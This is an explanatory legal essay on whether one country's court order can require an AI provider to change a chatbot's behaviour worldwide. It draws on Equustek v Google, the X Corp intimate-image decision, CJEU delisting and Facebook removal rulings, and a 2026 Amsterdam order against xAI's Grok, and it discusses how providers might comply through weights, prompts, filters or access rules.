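# Can one country's order change an AI model's behavior worldwide?

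## What a worldwide order asks of an AI provider

A worldwide order is an order from one country's court or authority that requires a company to do something, or stop doing it, everywhere. Judges were issuing such orders to internet companies well before most people had used an AI chatbot. On 28 June 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada voted seven to two to uphold an injunction requiring Google to remove a group of websites from its search results worldwide (Tomlinson, 2017, *Case Law, Canada*). In 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The company switched both off for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

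Google's task was simpler because it knew which sites to hide. An AI provider, meaning the company that develops a model or offers it to users, often has nothing so specific to remove, because a chatbot composes each answer when someone asks.

Suppose a chatbot run by a provider in country B keeps telling people who ask about a woman in country A that she once took bribes. She sues in A, and the court orders the provider to stop the chatbot from repeating the allegation. The provider has its staff, its servers and most of its money in B, which makes B its home state, the place where authorities can enforce an order against it. People use the chatbot in A, B and dozens of other countries, and the law in some of those other countries would let anyone repeat the allegation.

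A similar case has already arisen over a post written by a person. In April 2016 a Facebook user called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then chair of the Austrian Green Party, a "lousy traitor" and a "corrupt oaf". An Austrian court ordered Facebook to delete the post and watch for copies, but Facebook hid the post only from users in Austria (Daskal 2019, *Speech Across Borders*). Daskal distinguishes orders to delink a page from a search term, to take material down, to keep it off a service, and to do the monitoring that keeping it off requires. A court can impose any of these locally or globally. The order in the invented case is a keep-off order from the start, since there is no post to take down. The provider has to prevent sentences that have not been written yet, in any wording and for any user.

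### What a state may do beyond its borders

Lawyers divide a state's authority into three powers. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes its definitions of them from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, mostly through courts, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to obey it. Country A used its power to prescribe when its parliament wrote a defamation law, and its power to adjudicate when the court ruled for the woman. It would use its power to enforce if the provider ignored the ruling and bailiffs went to look for assets to seize.

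If a court in country A orders a provider to change its model worldwide, A cannot send officers into a data center in country B unless B agrees. A state may not carry out enforcement on another state's territory without that state's consent, as the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, set out in 2006. A can fine the provider, freeze its accounts in A, or tell local networks to block the chatbot. If the provider has nothing in A and is willing to lose its users there, the court depends on B's help or the provider's willingness to comply.

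The classic authority for this split is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France objected that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law permitting the prosecution. The court disagreed. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule permits it, but that at home it may apply its laws and its courts to things that happened abroad unless a rule forbids it. Lawyers usually mean this freedom at home by "the *Lotus* principle".

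The same judgment contains an early form of the effects principle. The collision affected the Turkish ship, which the judges treated like Turkish territory, and they knew of no rule that stopped Turkey from relying on that. It made no difference that the officer never meant to sink the ship. This is relevant to chatbots because usually nobody at the provider intended the harmful sentence either. H2O's *Territorial Principle* reprints the modern American wording of the principle, which lets a state make law about conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory.

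Both principles settle less than they seem to. The Restatement (Fourth) starts from the opposite position to the *Lotus* judges, allowing a state to regulate where there is a "genuine connection" between the state and the thing it regulates. Ryngaert regrets that it does not define the phrase further, and asks whether merely clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account should count. The International Law Commission noted that American use of the effects principle against foreign companies in competition cases drew international opposition.

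The connection looks strong for the woman in A, because she lives there and the people whose opinion of her matters most probably do too. It is weaker for an answer that a stranger reads on the other side of the world, and hardly anyone would say that A may regulate everything the chatbot writes. The effects principle gives the court in A a reason to act, but much less guidance on how far its order should go.

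### Power over the company and the reach of the order

A court with full power over a company may still have to decide where the company must obey its order. Svantesson (2024), in *Global content orders*, calls this the question of scope of jurisdiction. The order could apply in one country, the whole world or something in between.

The Google case shows that a court's power over a company and the reach of its order are separate questions. In the lower courts, the parties disputed whether a British Columbia court had power over Google at all. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, Google barely raised that point, according to Conflict of Laws' *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld*, and the main dispute was over the order's reach. According to Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect*, the majority held that a court with power over a company can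 restrain its conduct anywhere in the world when the injunction would otherwise be ineffective. On that view, a court with power over the company can issue a worldwide order, but the judge must still decide whether to grant one.

Svantesson accepts the distinction but warns judges against treating the two questions as entirely separate. A court's weak basis for hearing the case should count against a worldwide order, as should the fact that the company is uninvolved in the dispute or not at fault. In the invented case, a provider that sells subscriptions and keeps an office in A is therefore a much better candidate for a broad order than one whose website merely loads there.

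The test about strangers works against AI providers, because a chatbot's provider runs the system that wrote the sentence, whereas Google was an outsider to a quarrel between two other companies. Providers can answer that the user wrote it, with the model as a tool. The defendants argued this in a case about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people had used it to undress real people in photographs. The argument did not help them. In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the judge reasoned that xAI controls what Grok's image generator can do and is therefore the right party to restrain, whether or not it is also liable for the images.

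### Where a provider can change a model's behavior

Most people use hosted models, which they can reach only through the provider's servers. The provider can intervene in at least five places, and a change at any of them could more or less satisfy the court in A.

- The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The provider can train the model further until it stops producing the allegation. If one set of weights serves every country, the change arrives everywhere at once.
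- The system prompt is a standing text of instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. Adding a line about the woman takes minutes, though the model may not always follow it.
- Filters, often called safety classifiers, are separate programs that check requests or outputs and block the ones they flag. A filter could look for her name next to any mention of bribery.
- Search sources are the web pages that a chatbot looks up while it answers. The provider can exclude the pages that carry the allegation, which does nothing about what the model absorbed in training.
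- Access rules decide who may use the model, or some function of it, and from where. The crudest way to obey the court would be to close the service in A.

The two models that Anthropic switched off show how much these layers matter. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that they were the same model. Fable 5, the public version, sat behind classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. An order to change "the model" could therefore require very different amounts of work, depending on which layer the judge means.

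Judges can avoid the problem by ordering a result. The Amsterdam judge forbade certain images, left the method to xAI, and required written confirmation of how the company had complied. The court then doesn't need to understand the engineering, but the provider bears the technical risk. The defendants argued that nobody can guarantee 100% compliance. The judge still set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, partly because the claimant had still produced an undressing video of a real man three days before the hearing.

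All of this assumes that the provider holds the only copy of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, choosing the system prompt, filters, search tools and users. The provider can still fix the chatbot on its own website, take down its download page and publish corrected weights, but it cannot make anyone replace the old file. If the provider in B had released its weights before the woman sued, other people's copies would keep producing the allegation, however broad the order from the court in A, until somebody pursued the people running them one by one.

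### Three ways an order reaches abroad

The court may explicitly make its order worldwide, as in the Canadian order against Google. In the invented case, the provider would have to stop the chatbot from repeating the allegation to users in any country, including users in B who have a legal right to read it.

A court may instead protect a person wherever the output appears. The Amsterdam District Court forbade xAI to generate or distribute images that undress residents of the Netherlands without their express consent. The ban depends on where the person pictured lives, not on where the user is, so it covers a user in Brazil who undresses a photograph of someone living in Utrecht. The court's reasoning again follows the effects principle. It found that the damage occurs in the Netherlands even where X, the American company behind the social network, helps spread such images outside the country.

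Unlike the other ban, the ban on child sexual abuse material covers only what xAI does "in the Netherlands". Such images can show people who do not exist, and the judge held that a Dutch court could not rule on whether spreading pictures of fictional people abroad is lawful. The two bans differ in reach because they use different criteria, meaning the facts that decide whether an output or use falls under the order. If an order for the woman in A used her residence as its criterion, it would cover the allegation in every country, even without the word "worldwide".

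Finally, an order may be limited on paper while the provider has no way to apply the limit. Suppose the court in A protects only users in A, and the provider can find no reliable fix short of retraining the one model it runs for everybody. Then the whole world gets A's version. How well providers can divide a model's behavior by country differs from layer to layer. Offlimits, the foundation that won the Amsterdam case, announced that xAI may no longer offer the undressing function anywhere, because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live (Offlimits, 2026). The judge did not write that into the order, and a provider that could identify Dutch residents would be free to block the function only for pictures of them, although it is hard to see how a provider could tell from a photograph where someone lives.

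The US directive of June 2026 produced the same kind of spillover. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens were still free to use both models under the directive, but they lost access too because, according to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. This order came from the provider's home state, which has power over its offices and staff, whereas the court in A has no such power over the provider in B.

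Courts can easily overlook this kind of spillover. A judge considering a worldwide order has to address objections based on comity, the restraint and respect that one state's courts show towards the laws and decisions of other states. If the order covers only country A, the judge may never hear those objections, even if the provider then changes its chatbot for every user worldwide.

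## Canadian orders against Google and X, and the argument from an effective remedy

The Canadian courts ordered Google to act worldwide only after a smaller measure had failed.

Equustek Solutions, a small company in British Columbia, makes devices that let industrial machines from different manufacturers communicate. Its distributor Datalink, a group of companies run by Morgan Jack, secretly developed a rival device, the GW1000, and shipped it to customers who had ordered Equustek's. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia's *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2024), Jack had the packages include a document directing buyers to a website that was not in Google's index, so that Equustek's owner would not find it. The site became searchable in 2011, and Equustek sued that April.

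According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc* (2017), a judge ordered Datalink in September 2011 to return Equustek's documents and post a notice that it no longer distributed Equustek's products. Datalink did not properly comply, then abandoned its defence and left the province. Another judge froze its assets worldwide, and a third issued a warrant for Jack's arrest, which was still outstanding in 2017. Datalink kept selling the GW1000 from an unknown location to customers around the world.

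Equustek could not get the companies hosting the websites to take them down, so in September 2012 it asked Google to remove the sites from its search results. Google refused, but offered to remove specific pages if Equustek first obtained an order barring Datalink from doing business online. Equustek got that order in December, and by the end of January Google had removed 345 pages.

This did little good. Google had removed only individual pages, not whole sites, so Datalink moved the material to new pages. Google had also removed them only from google.ca, the version it showed Canadian users by default, and someone in Vancouver could reach the other versions by typing another country's Google address. Most buyers of the GW1000 were outside Canada anyway.

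On 13 June 2014, Justice Fenlon of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, the province's trial court, gave Google 14 days to delist the Datalink sites worldwide. Her order was an interim injunction, meant to last until the end of the trial. *Google ordered by BC court to block websites selling pirated goods* (Sookman, 2014) reports that the Court of Appeal refused to suspend the order while Google appealed. Google complied, and it lost its appeals in the Court of Appeal in 2015 and the Supreme Court of Canada in 2017.

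### The majority's argument and the dissent

Justice Abella wrote for the seven judges in the majority. Her reasoning could apply to many companies besides search engines, and it comes down to five premises:

1. The court has power over the company.
2. Most of the harm happens abroad.
3. No local measure would prevent the harm.
4. Obeying worldwide costs the company little.
5. The company can come back to court if obeying would make it break a foreign law.

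She concluded from these that a worldwide order was fair. Justices Côté and Rowe dissented. They agreed that the court had the power to make the order but thought it should not have used it.

The courts based their power over Google on its advertising and search business in British Columbia, and Google no longer disputed that power. It still objected to being bound by an order in somebody else's lawsuit. The majority replied that courts already make outsiders help, for example by requiring banks to freeze a defendant's money and internet providers to reveal who is behind an anonymous account. The dissenters thought these comparisons failed because such orders make outsiders hold assets or hand over information, whereas Google had to act against the wrongdoing itself. They also thought Google had not helped Datalink disobey the December 2012 order, because Datalink broke it as soon as it opened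 a website, whether or not any customer found the site through Google. They argued that if Google counted as a helper, the local power company might too.

That is a fair reading of the 2012 order, but it leaves out how the harm came about. Both sides accepted that Datalink could not run a viable business without appearing in Google's results. Datalink did not depend on its power company in the same way, since it could presumably have switched to another.

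The dissenters doubted that Equustek had proved a wrong at all, since Datalink had stopped defending itself and no court had examined the evidence in depth. They did not dispute where the sales took place. In May 2020, after a 73-day trial, the judge found Jack and Datalink liable for breach of confidence, passing off, copyright infringement and conspiracy. Equustek calculated that the awards, with interest, came to about C$11 million by the time of its appeal. The interim order had therefore protected a genuine claim, although the judges who upheld it in 2017 could not have known the outcome of the trial.

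The majority reasoned that if Google delisted the sites only on google.ca, foreign customers would keep buying and Canadian customers could easily find the sites on another version of Google. The dissenters answered that nobody had shown that the worldwide order worked either. Customers could still find Datalink through other search engines, links, bookmarks or email. Equustek also had other options. Datalink had assets in France, and the Court of Appeal had urged Equustek to ask the French courts to freeze them.

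The first of these objections seems weak, because Google handled 70 to 75 percent of the world's searches, and an order that cuts a seller off from most of its customers is useful even if some still find it. The point about France is harder to answer. A French court could have tried to freeze Datalink's money without anyone telling Google what to show people in Brazil, though a freeze might not have closed the websites.

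The majority saw little burden on Google, which admitted that it could remove the sites from its search results fairly easily. Google already removed links to child sexual abuse material and to pages that copyright owners complained about. The majority also stressed that the order did not require Google to monitor the internet. The dissenters pointed to the burden on the court, which had amended the list of sites at least seven times between November 2014 and March 2016 as Datalink opened new ones.

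This premise is the hardest to apply to AI models. To keep a chatbot from repeating an allegation, its provider might have to check every answer, which comes close to the monitoring the majority said it was not ordering. A court could still find the burden acceptable, but it would need evidence about the particular model and could not rely on the finding about Google alone.

Google argued that another country might not have allowed such an order, or might even forbid Google to obey it. The majority called this theoretical. Google had acknowledged that most countries would probably regard selling pirated products as a legal wrong, and if it found a real conflict, it could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order. Equustek did not have to show that the order was lawful in every country.

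The dissenters disputed that the order was temporary, though they did not attack this safeguard directly. Equustek had been free for about five years to ask for judgment against the absent Datalink but had not done so, and they thought the worldwide order left it little reason ever to go to trial. Equustek did go to trial, but the dissenters were closer to the truth about how long the dispute with Google would last. In January 2021 Equustek gave notice that it wanted a permanent worldwide order against Google. More than two years later, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack* (2023), the judge was still deciding whether Google could see the trial evidence before responding, which she allowed. Google's lawyer also wanted to know whether a final order should have an end date, since the award for future losses covered only 15 years.

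### Google goes back to court

Google tested the safeguard within a year. It obtained a US order that made the Canadian injunction unenforceable in the United States, then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to cancel or change the injunction. Justice Smith refused in April 2018 (*Equustek Solutions Inc. v. Jack*).

Justice Smith held that the American ruling did not show that the injunction required Google to break American law. The injunction would have done so if, for instance, Datalink had won a US order forcing Google to link to its websites. But American law left Google free to list the sites or not. The injunction took that choice away, but injunctions often stop people from doing things that would otherwise be lawful. Google also argued that the injunction offended core American values. Justice Smith was not persuaded, because the US judge had expressly left the constitutional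 free speech question open and had heard no opposing argument.

The Court of Appeal had been more cautious in 2015. In a passage that Justice Smith quoted, it warned that a court should not make an order if there was a realistic possibility that it would offend another state's core values. Under that test, a company could object that an order would deprive foreign readers of something their own country strongly protects. Justice Smith's main test is only whether the order would require the company to break a law.

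Companies will rarely be able to show the judge that an order conflicts with another country's law. Many laws forbid publishing something, but few force a search engine to show a particular page or a chatbot to give a particular answer. A provider can therefore nearly always obey the strictest order without breaking the law anywhere else. Being able to go back to the judge protects companies from contradictory orders, but it does much less for people in other countries who lose access to material that is legal where they live.

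### X and the order based on a statute

Eight years after the Supreme Court's ruling, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal penalized a company for geoblocking, which means hiding content only from users who appear to be in a given country. The tribunal decides certain disputes outside the ordinary courts. Under the province's Intimate Images Protection Act, it can order people and internet companies to take down intimate images shared without consent. The Act also covers AI-generated deepfakes, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

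The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Re X Corp* (2025) concerned an image of a woman whom the tribunal called TR. In March 2025 the tribunal had ordered internet companies to remove the image from their platforms. X could not geoblock a single province, so it hid the image from users throughout Canada and left it visible everywhere else. One account kept posting the image, and X promptly geoblocked further posts as TR reported them.

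X argued that a province's authority stops at its borders, so the order could require only geoblocking. Eric Regehr, the tribunal's vice chair, rejected this on 4 September 2025 and imposed the maximum penalty of C$100,000. The order required X to remove the image, and X "did something less". The law allows up to C$5,000 a day, and Regehr counted 92 days, so about C$1,100 a day was enough to reach the cap.

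The tribunal gave X little credit for acting quickly. Regehr reasoned that part of TR's harm was knowing that most of the world's population could still see the image on X. People in Canada could also see it by using a VPN, which can make a user appear to be in another country. X gave no reason for choosing geoblocking, and the tribunal saw no technical obstacle to deleting the posts.

X's lawyers hadn't mentioned the Google case, though it looks like an obvious precedent. Regehr raised it himself and decided that its principles did not apply, because the two orders drew on different kinds of power. Justice Fenlon had used the court's equitable power, a broad discretion to grant whatever remedy seems fair in the circumstances. A judge using that power has to weigh how far the order should reach. The tribunal was applying a statute that listed removal among the orders it could make against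 internet companies. If removal reached too far, the legislature had gone too far in writing the Act, and the question became whether Canada's constitution lets a province pass such a law.

The tribunal has no authority to decide constitutional arguments, so Regehr had to presume that the Act was valid and that it gave the tribunal authority to make "a protection order with global effect". The tribunal also didn't have to weigh the interests of other countries, as a court using its equitable power would. The decision is therefore weak support for the claim that a province can regulate content worldwide.

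X had not explicitly called its argument constitutional, and a court could instead take it as an argument about how to interpret the Act: a provincial law requiring removal should be read to require it only for people in the province. That reading would leave the Act valid but narrow the order. It would be awkward to apply, since deleting a post removes it for everyone.

X asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the decision in November 2025. It said in its petition that it had "promptly complied" by blocking the image in Canada (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she was "deeply disturbed" by the challenge (Government of British Columbia, 2025). The application was still pending on 11 December, when CANTECH Law's *X challenges global 'blocking order'* (2025) covered it, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled since. The reach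 of a provincial statute is also at issue in British Columbia's dispute with the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

Amendments to the Act that took effect in 2026 let the tribunal change a protection order when needed. This gives companies an option a little like Google's permission to return to court, though the province's announcement does not mention conflicts with foreign law.

### If a local block had been enough

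Even if Datalink had sold the GW1000 only to customers in Canada, Equustek could have argued in 2014 that only a worldwide order would be effective, because Canadians could switch to another version of Google with a click. Justice Fenlon thought Google had to block the sites on all its versions for the order to work "even within Canada".

By 2018 that reason mostly no longer applied. Google now chose results by the user's location, whichever Google address the user typed, so a Canadian had to take specific steps to get around a local block. Justice Smith called this "at best, a partial answer" because most of Datalink's sales were abroad. If Datalink had sold only in Canada, the change would have been close to a complete answer, and the majority's argument would have supported an order limited to Canada.

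The courts considered the worldwide order effective even though people could still reach Datalink through other search engines and its new sites. Equustek might object that some Canadians would still get around a local block, but the courts could hardly reject one for letting a few people through. The majority did not say how much circumvention would make an order ineffective.

A similar answer would apply to the invented woman in country A. If the people whose opinion of her matters live in A, a filter that works for users there prevents most of the damage. If she is applying for jobs in B, she has a reason to ask for the filter in B too, but not in every country where the chatbot is available.

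This argument depends on knowing where the harm happens. Equustek could count its lost sales by country, but TR could not divide her distress that way. Regehr called geoblocking "really not a solution at all" for someone who knows that people elsewhere can still see the image. If that knowledge is the harm, no local measure is enough, and the argument always leads to a worldwide order.

That may well be the right result for intimate images. But the woman in A could make the same argument about the bribery allegation, since she too knows that strangers abroad can read it. Justice Abella had little reason to worry about foreign readers because the websites were selling a product built on stolen trade secrets, but a judge in A would have to, since repeating the allegation is legal in some of those readers' countries.

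## How European courts set the reach of delisting and removal orders

European judges had to consider readers in other countries early on, because the EU gives people a right against search engines that many of those countries do not recognize. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for the national courts, held that people can make a search engine remove links to certain pages from the results for their name. This right to delisting, often called the right to be forgotten, has been based since May 2018 on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

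In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the CJEU restated that the right to delisting affects only searches for the person's name, and the page itself stays online. The right can cover a lawful page, and the person does not have to prove that the link harmed them. As a rule, their privacy outweighs both the search engine's financial interest and the public's interest in finding the page under that name, though the public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life.

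Google applied successful delisting requests only on its sites for EU member states, such as google.fr. On 21 May 2015 the president of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, told the company to delist on all its domains. Google refused, but after the CNIL's deadline had passed, it offered to geoblock the links for anyone who appeared to be searching from the requester's country of residence, whichever Google address they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google €100,000 in March 2016.

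The CNIL believed that delisting had to cover every search, wherever the user was, to protect people properly. Google appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which noted that people in France could open any of Google's national sites and that all of them drew on the same index. It concluded that the whole search engine carried out a single act of processing personal data, and that French law applied to it because Google's French subsidiary sold advertising for the search engine. This did not settle how far the delisting had to reach, so the Conseil d'État referred that question to the CJEU.

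### What EU law requires of a search engine

The CJEU ruled on 24 September 2019 and began by accepting much of the CNIL's case. It agreed that worldwide delisting would fully achieve the EU's aim of protecting personal data. It also said that when someone outside the EU finds a link, this can have "immediate and substantial effects" inside the EU on a person whose life is centered there. Under this reasoning, which applies the effects principle to search results, the EU legislature could require worldwide delisting.

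But the judges found that the legislature had not extended the right to delisting beyond the EU. Many countries have no such right or treat it differently, and the balance between privacy and access to information varies greatly between them. Article 17 of the GDPR sets that balance for the EU, and nothing in its wording applies it elsewhere. The GDPR also gives national data protection authorities a procedure for reaching joint decisions when the public interest differs between member states, but it has no such procedure for dealing with countries outside the EU. A search engine that grants a delisting request therefore has no duty under EU law to delist on all its versions.

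This protects foreign readers less than it may seem to. The court ruled as it did because the legislature had not required worldwide delisting, and a future law could. It did not hold that worldwide delisting would wrong other countries, although Advocate General Szpunar had warned in *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (2019) that other states might copy a worldwide European rule.

Within the EU, Google must in principle delist links for all member states, so the CNIL could expect more than the single-country block Google had offered. Google must also prevent people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name, or at least "seriously" discourage them. By then Google was choosing results by the user's location, and the CJEU left the French court to check whether that was enough.

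"Seriously discourage" is a loose standard, but the Canadian judges had set none. A block can meet the European standard even if a few determined users get around it, so it is harder to argue for a worldwide order just because VPNs exist.

The paragraph just before the court's formal answer has mattered more to later cases than the rest of the judgment. In it, the court said that EU law does not require worldwide delisting, but "it also does not prohibit such a practice". A national court or data protection authority may weigh the person's privacy against freedom of information under its own country's standards of fundamental rights, and may then order delisting on every version of the search engine.

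### Removing a post and its equivalents

Nine days later the court ruled in the dispute over a Facebook post about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. According to the CJEU's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), a user had shared an article about the Greens' position on a minimum income for refugees, with her photograph, and added insults. In July 2016 she asked Facebook to delete the comment. In December the Commercial Court in Vienna ordered Facebook to stop spreading pictures of her alongside the same allegations or words of equivalent meaning. An appeal court narrowed the order so that Facebook had to act on equivalent wording only once it knew about it. The Austrian Supreme Court then asked the CJEU what such an order could require.

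The EU's e-commerce directive then set the rules for hosts, meaning companies that store what their users post. It shielded hosts from liability for illegal posts they did not know about, and it barred member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything they stored. It still let courts order a host to end or prevent a particular infringement.

Once a court has found a statement illegal, it may order the host to remove identical copies, whoever posts them. Social network users share content quickly, so there is a real risk that the statement will reappear, and searching for one known text is not general monitoring.

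The judges had more trouble with equivalent statements. They reasoned that a defamatory statement is illegal because of its message, whatever its exact words. If an order covered only those words, anyone could evade it by changing a few, and the victim would have to keep going back to court. An order may therefore cover statements whose message remains essentially unchanged. It must specify what the host should look for, such as the person's name, the circumstances of the original infringement and the content the court found illegal. The differences in wording must also be small enough that the host need not make "an independent assessment". The judges thought that hosts could use automated tools to search within those limits.

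IRIS, a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, reported that Facebook and digital rights activists criticized equivalent content as "a vague concept" that could severely restrict free expression.

The CJEU spent only a few sentences on worldwide effect, which the Austrian judges had asked about without explaining their doubts. It observed that the directive put no territorial limit on the measures a national court could take, and concluded that the directive did not stop an order from having effect worldwide. But because the EU legislature had wanted its rules to be consistent with international ones, member states had to take "due account" of international rules. The court did not identify any that might limit an order, so national judges got no help in applying this requirement.

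### Why the two judgments are compatible

The CJEU's Google and Facebook rulings are consistent because they answered different questions. The French court had asked whether EU law obliges a search engine to delist worldwide, and the Austrian court had asked whether EU law forbids a worldwide removal order. The CJEU answered no to both. In a paragraph it added to the Google ruling, it also said that EU law does not forbid worldwide delisting orders, which matches its answer on removal orders in the Facebook case a month later. The rulings can look contradictory because Google avoided a worldwide duty while Facebook failed to rule one out, and Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019) reported that complaint.

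Suppose country A, where the woman in the invented case lives, is an EU member state. To get a worldwide order against the chatbot's provider, she needs a basis in A's own law, and the judge has to decide whether that law allows an order that broad. Neither judgment entitles her to one, but the provider can't defeat her request simply by citing the Google ruling.

### How national courts used their freedom

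The Conseil d'État found no such basis in French law when it annulled Google's fine on 27 March 2020, as Blocman (2020) explains in *Annulment of CNIL's demand that Google apply de-referencing*. The CNIL had fined Google on the view that only worldwide delisting would satisfy the right, which the CJEU had since rejected. The CNIL then relied on the added paragraph, but the Conseil d'État replied that no French legislation allowed delisting to extend beyond EU territory, and that the CNIL had not weighed privacy against freedom of information. Weighing those interests would have cured only the second defect, because the CNIL would still have lacked legislation authorizing the order. The Conseil d'État's *Feuilles roses* (2020), a digest of its decisions, summarizes the ruling as holding that the CNIL could not impose worldwide delisting by itself.

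The Italian Court of Cassation read the same paragraph and reached the opposite result in November 2022. The claimant had been under criminal investigation until a judge closed the case as unfounded, but outdated reports were still online. Google had already delisted them on its European versions. *The Italian Court of Cassation allows global delisting/removal orders against search engines* (Apa and Foco, 2023) reports that the Italian data protection authority ordered Google in 2017 to delist them on its other versions too. A Milan court limited the order to the EU in 2020, and the authority appealed and won.

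Peron (2023), in *Sul diritto all'oblio e obblighi di deindicizzazione globale*, quotes the Italian Court of Cassation, which held that the protection of personal data has a constitutional basis in Italy and cannot be limited by territory, especially since information spreads so freely online. The judges relied on that right to reach beyond Italy's borders, whereas the French Conseil d'État had looked for a statute that extended French law abroad.

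The Italian court also held that only Italian and European standards count in the balancing. Another country's view of privacy and free expression does not become relevant just because Google has to delist results on its version for that country. This is a surprisingly narrow way to weigh an order meant to change what people abroad can find. The court did recognize that global orders might conflict with foreign laws, according to Global Data Review's *Google loses another global right to be forgotten appeal* (2022). In its earlier Google case, the CJEU had treated differences between countries as a reason for caution.

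The claimant had shown a need for an order with wide reach, because they lived and worked outside Europe, where delisting on google.it would have done them little good. But their absence from Europe also weakens Italy's claim to decide the matter. The CJEU had justified a possible worldwide duty to delist by the harm done inside the EU to someone whose life is centered there, and this claimant's life seems to have been centered elsewhere. If the damage arose where the claimant lived and worked, a narrower order might also have sufficed, requiring Google to delist the pages only in the EU and that country.

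In Austria, an order's reach has depended greatly on what the parties asked for. A right-wing politician's Facebook page carried an edited picture of a presenter from the public broadcaster ORF with Pinocchio, under a headline calling ORF a place where lies become news. ORF sued Facebook over its copyright in the picture and over the accusation of lying. According to Schultes (2020), in *Austrian Supreme Court*, the judges held in March 2020 that a copyright order could apply only in Austria, because each country's copyright applies only on its own territory. An order protecting ORF's reputation could have applied worldwide, but ORF had not asked for that.

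The Austrian Supreme Court's *RS OGH 2020/3/30 4Ob36/20b* (2020) officially states the general rule that a claimant who wants protection beyond Austria must say so clearly. Otherwise, the court will assume that protection within Austria is enough. IPKat's *Austria's highest civil court applies CJEU Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling* (2020) criticized the court for having "missed (or dodged)" a chance to explain how a worldwide order could respect international law.

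The court had another opportunity to decide the issue of reach that September, when Glawischnig-Piesczek's own case came back, but this time Facebook had not raised it. The Austrian Supreme Court's *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist* reports that Facebook did not ask for a limit to Austria until its appeal, lost, and then dropped the request. The Supreme Court upheld the injunction without deciding how far it should reach, so the case that produced Europe's best-known ruling on worldwide removal ended without Austria's highest civil court explaining why the order should apply worldwide. A provider that wants a national limit should ask for one at the start and repeat the request at each stage of appeal.

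A more recent Italian ruling concerns whether courts must balance competing rights before ordering any delisting, worldwide or not. A well-known lawyer asked Google to delist news about a criminal investigation that a court in Bari had dismissed, and Google agreed only in part. The lawyer argued that the dismissal, with a note from the court registry under a new procedural rule, automatically created a right to delisting. The Court of Cassation rejected the appeal in order no. 34217/2025, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), the firm that represented Google. MediaLaws' *The Italian Supreme Court reaffirms the non-derogable balancing* indicates that judges still have to weigh delisting against freedom of expression. The dispute was not about geographic reach, so the 2022 ruling remains the important one on that point.

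### Equivalent statements from a chatbot

Facebook could search its stored posts for the insult and delete the matches. A chatbot generates new wording for each answer, so it will rarely repeat the allegation against the woman in A in the exact words that the court examined. An order against a chatbot therefore has to target the meaning of the allegation. It would apply almost entirely to equivalent statements, which were only an addition to the main order against Facebook.

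Even in the Austrian case, wording doesn't reliably indicate meaning. The same insult is translated as "rotten traitor" in the Supreme Court's English summary and as "lousy traitor" in Schultes, so a filter set to catch one phrase would miss the other.

The Austrian Supreme Court tried to set a workable test for equivalence in *RS OGH 2020/3/30 4Ob36/20b, 6Ob195/19y* (2020). A statement is equivalent if its core matches the illegal one, and either a layperson can see this at first glance or technical means such as filter software can detect it. Schultes takes this to mean that Facebook may need people to check statements where no tool exists, though they need not be lawyers. The CJEU had assumed that automated tools would be enough, and HateAid's *Glawischnig-Urteil* (2022) notes that it left many questions about tools and manual checks unanswered.

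A provider could not have a person read every chatbot answer before the user sees it, but it could have another language model check each one. That model would catch paraphrases far better than a list of banned words would. The harder part is specifying what it should block.

Suppose the order names the woman and forbids the claim that she took bribes. It also covers "She accepted cash in return for favors", which makes the same claim in different words. It doesn't cover "A court found that she never took bribes", but a crude filter would block that sentence because it contains the forbidden words, and so hide the fact that she had been cleared. If a user asks whether she took bribes and the chatbot replies "Yes", the reply repeats the allegation without containing her name or the forbidden words, so the filter has to check the question as well.

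The chatbot might generate a claim that she went on holiday at a builder's expense. The holiday could be a bribe, an innocent visit to a friend or a fabrication, and to decide which, the provider would have to investigate something the court never examined. The CJEU's limit on independent assessment would therefore keep this answer outside the order, and the woman would have to go back to court. She might have to do this more than once, because chatbots can easily add new details to an old accusation.

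A chatbot provider might not be able to rely on that limit. The CJEU derived it from rules for companies that store information supplied by their users, but a chatbot generates its own answers. The directive's preamble also excluded services from providers established outside the EU, whereas Glawischnig-Piesczek had sued Facebook's Irish company. If those rules do not protect the provider in B, a court in A might be able to demand much wider checking, subject to its national law. The Amsterdam judge in the Grok case, for example, banned a whole category of images without listing particular files.

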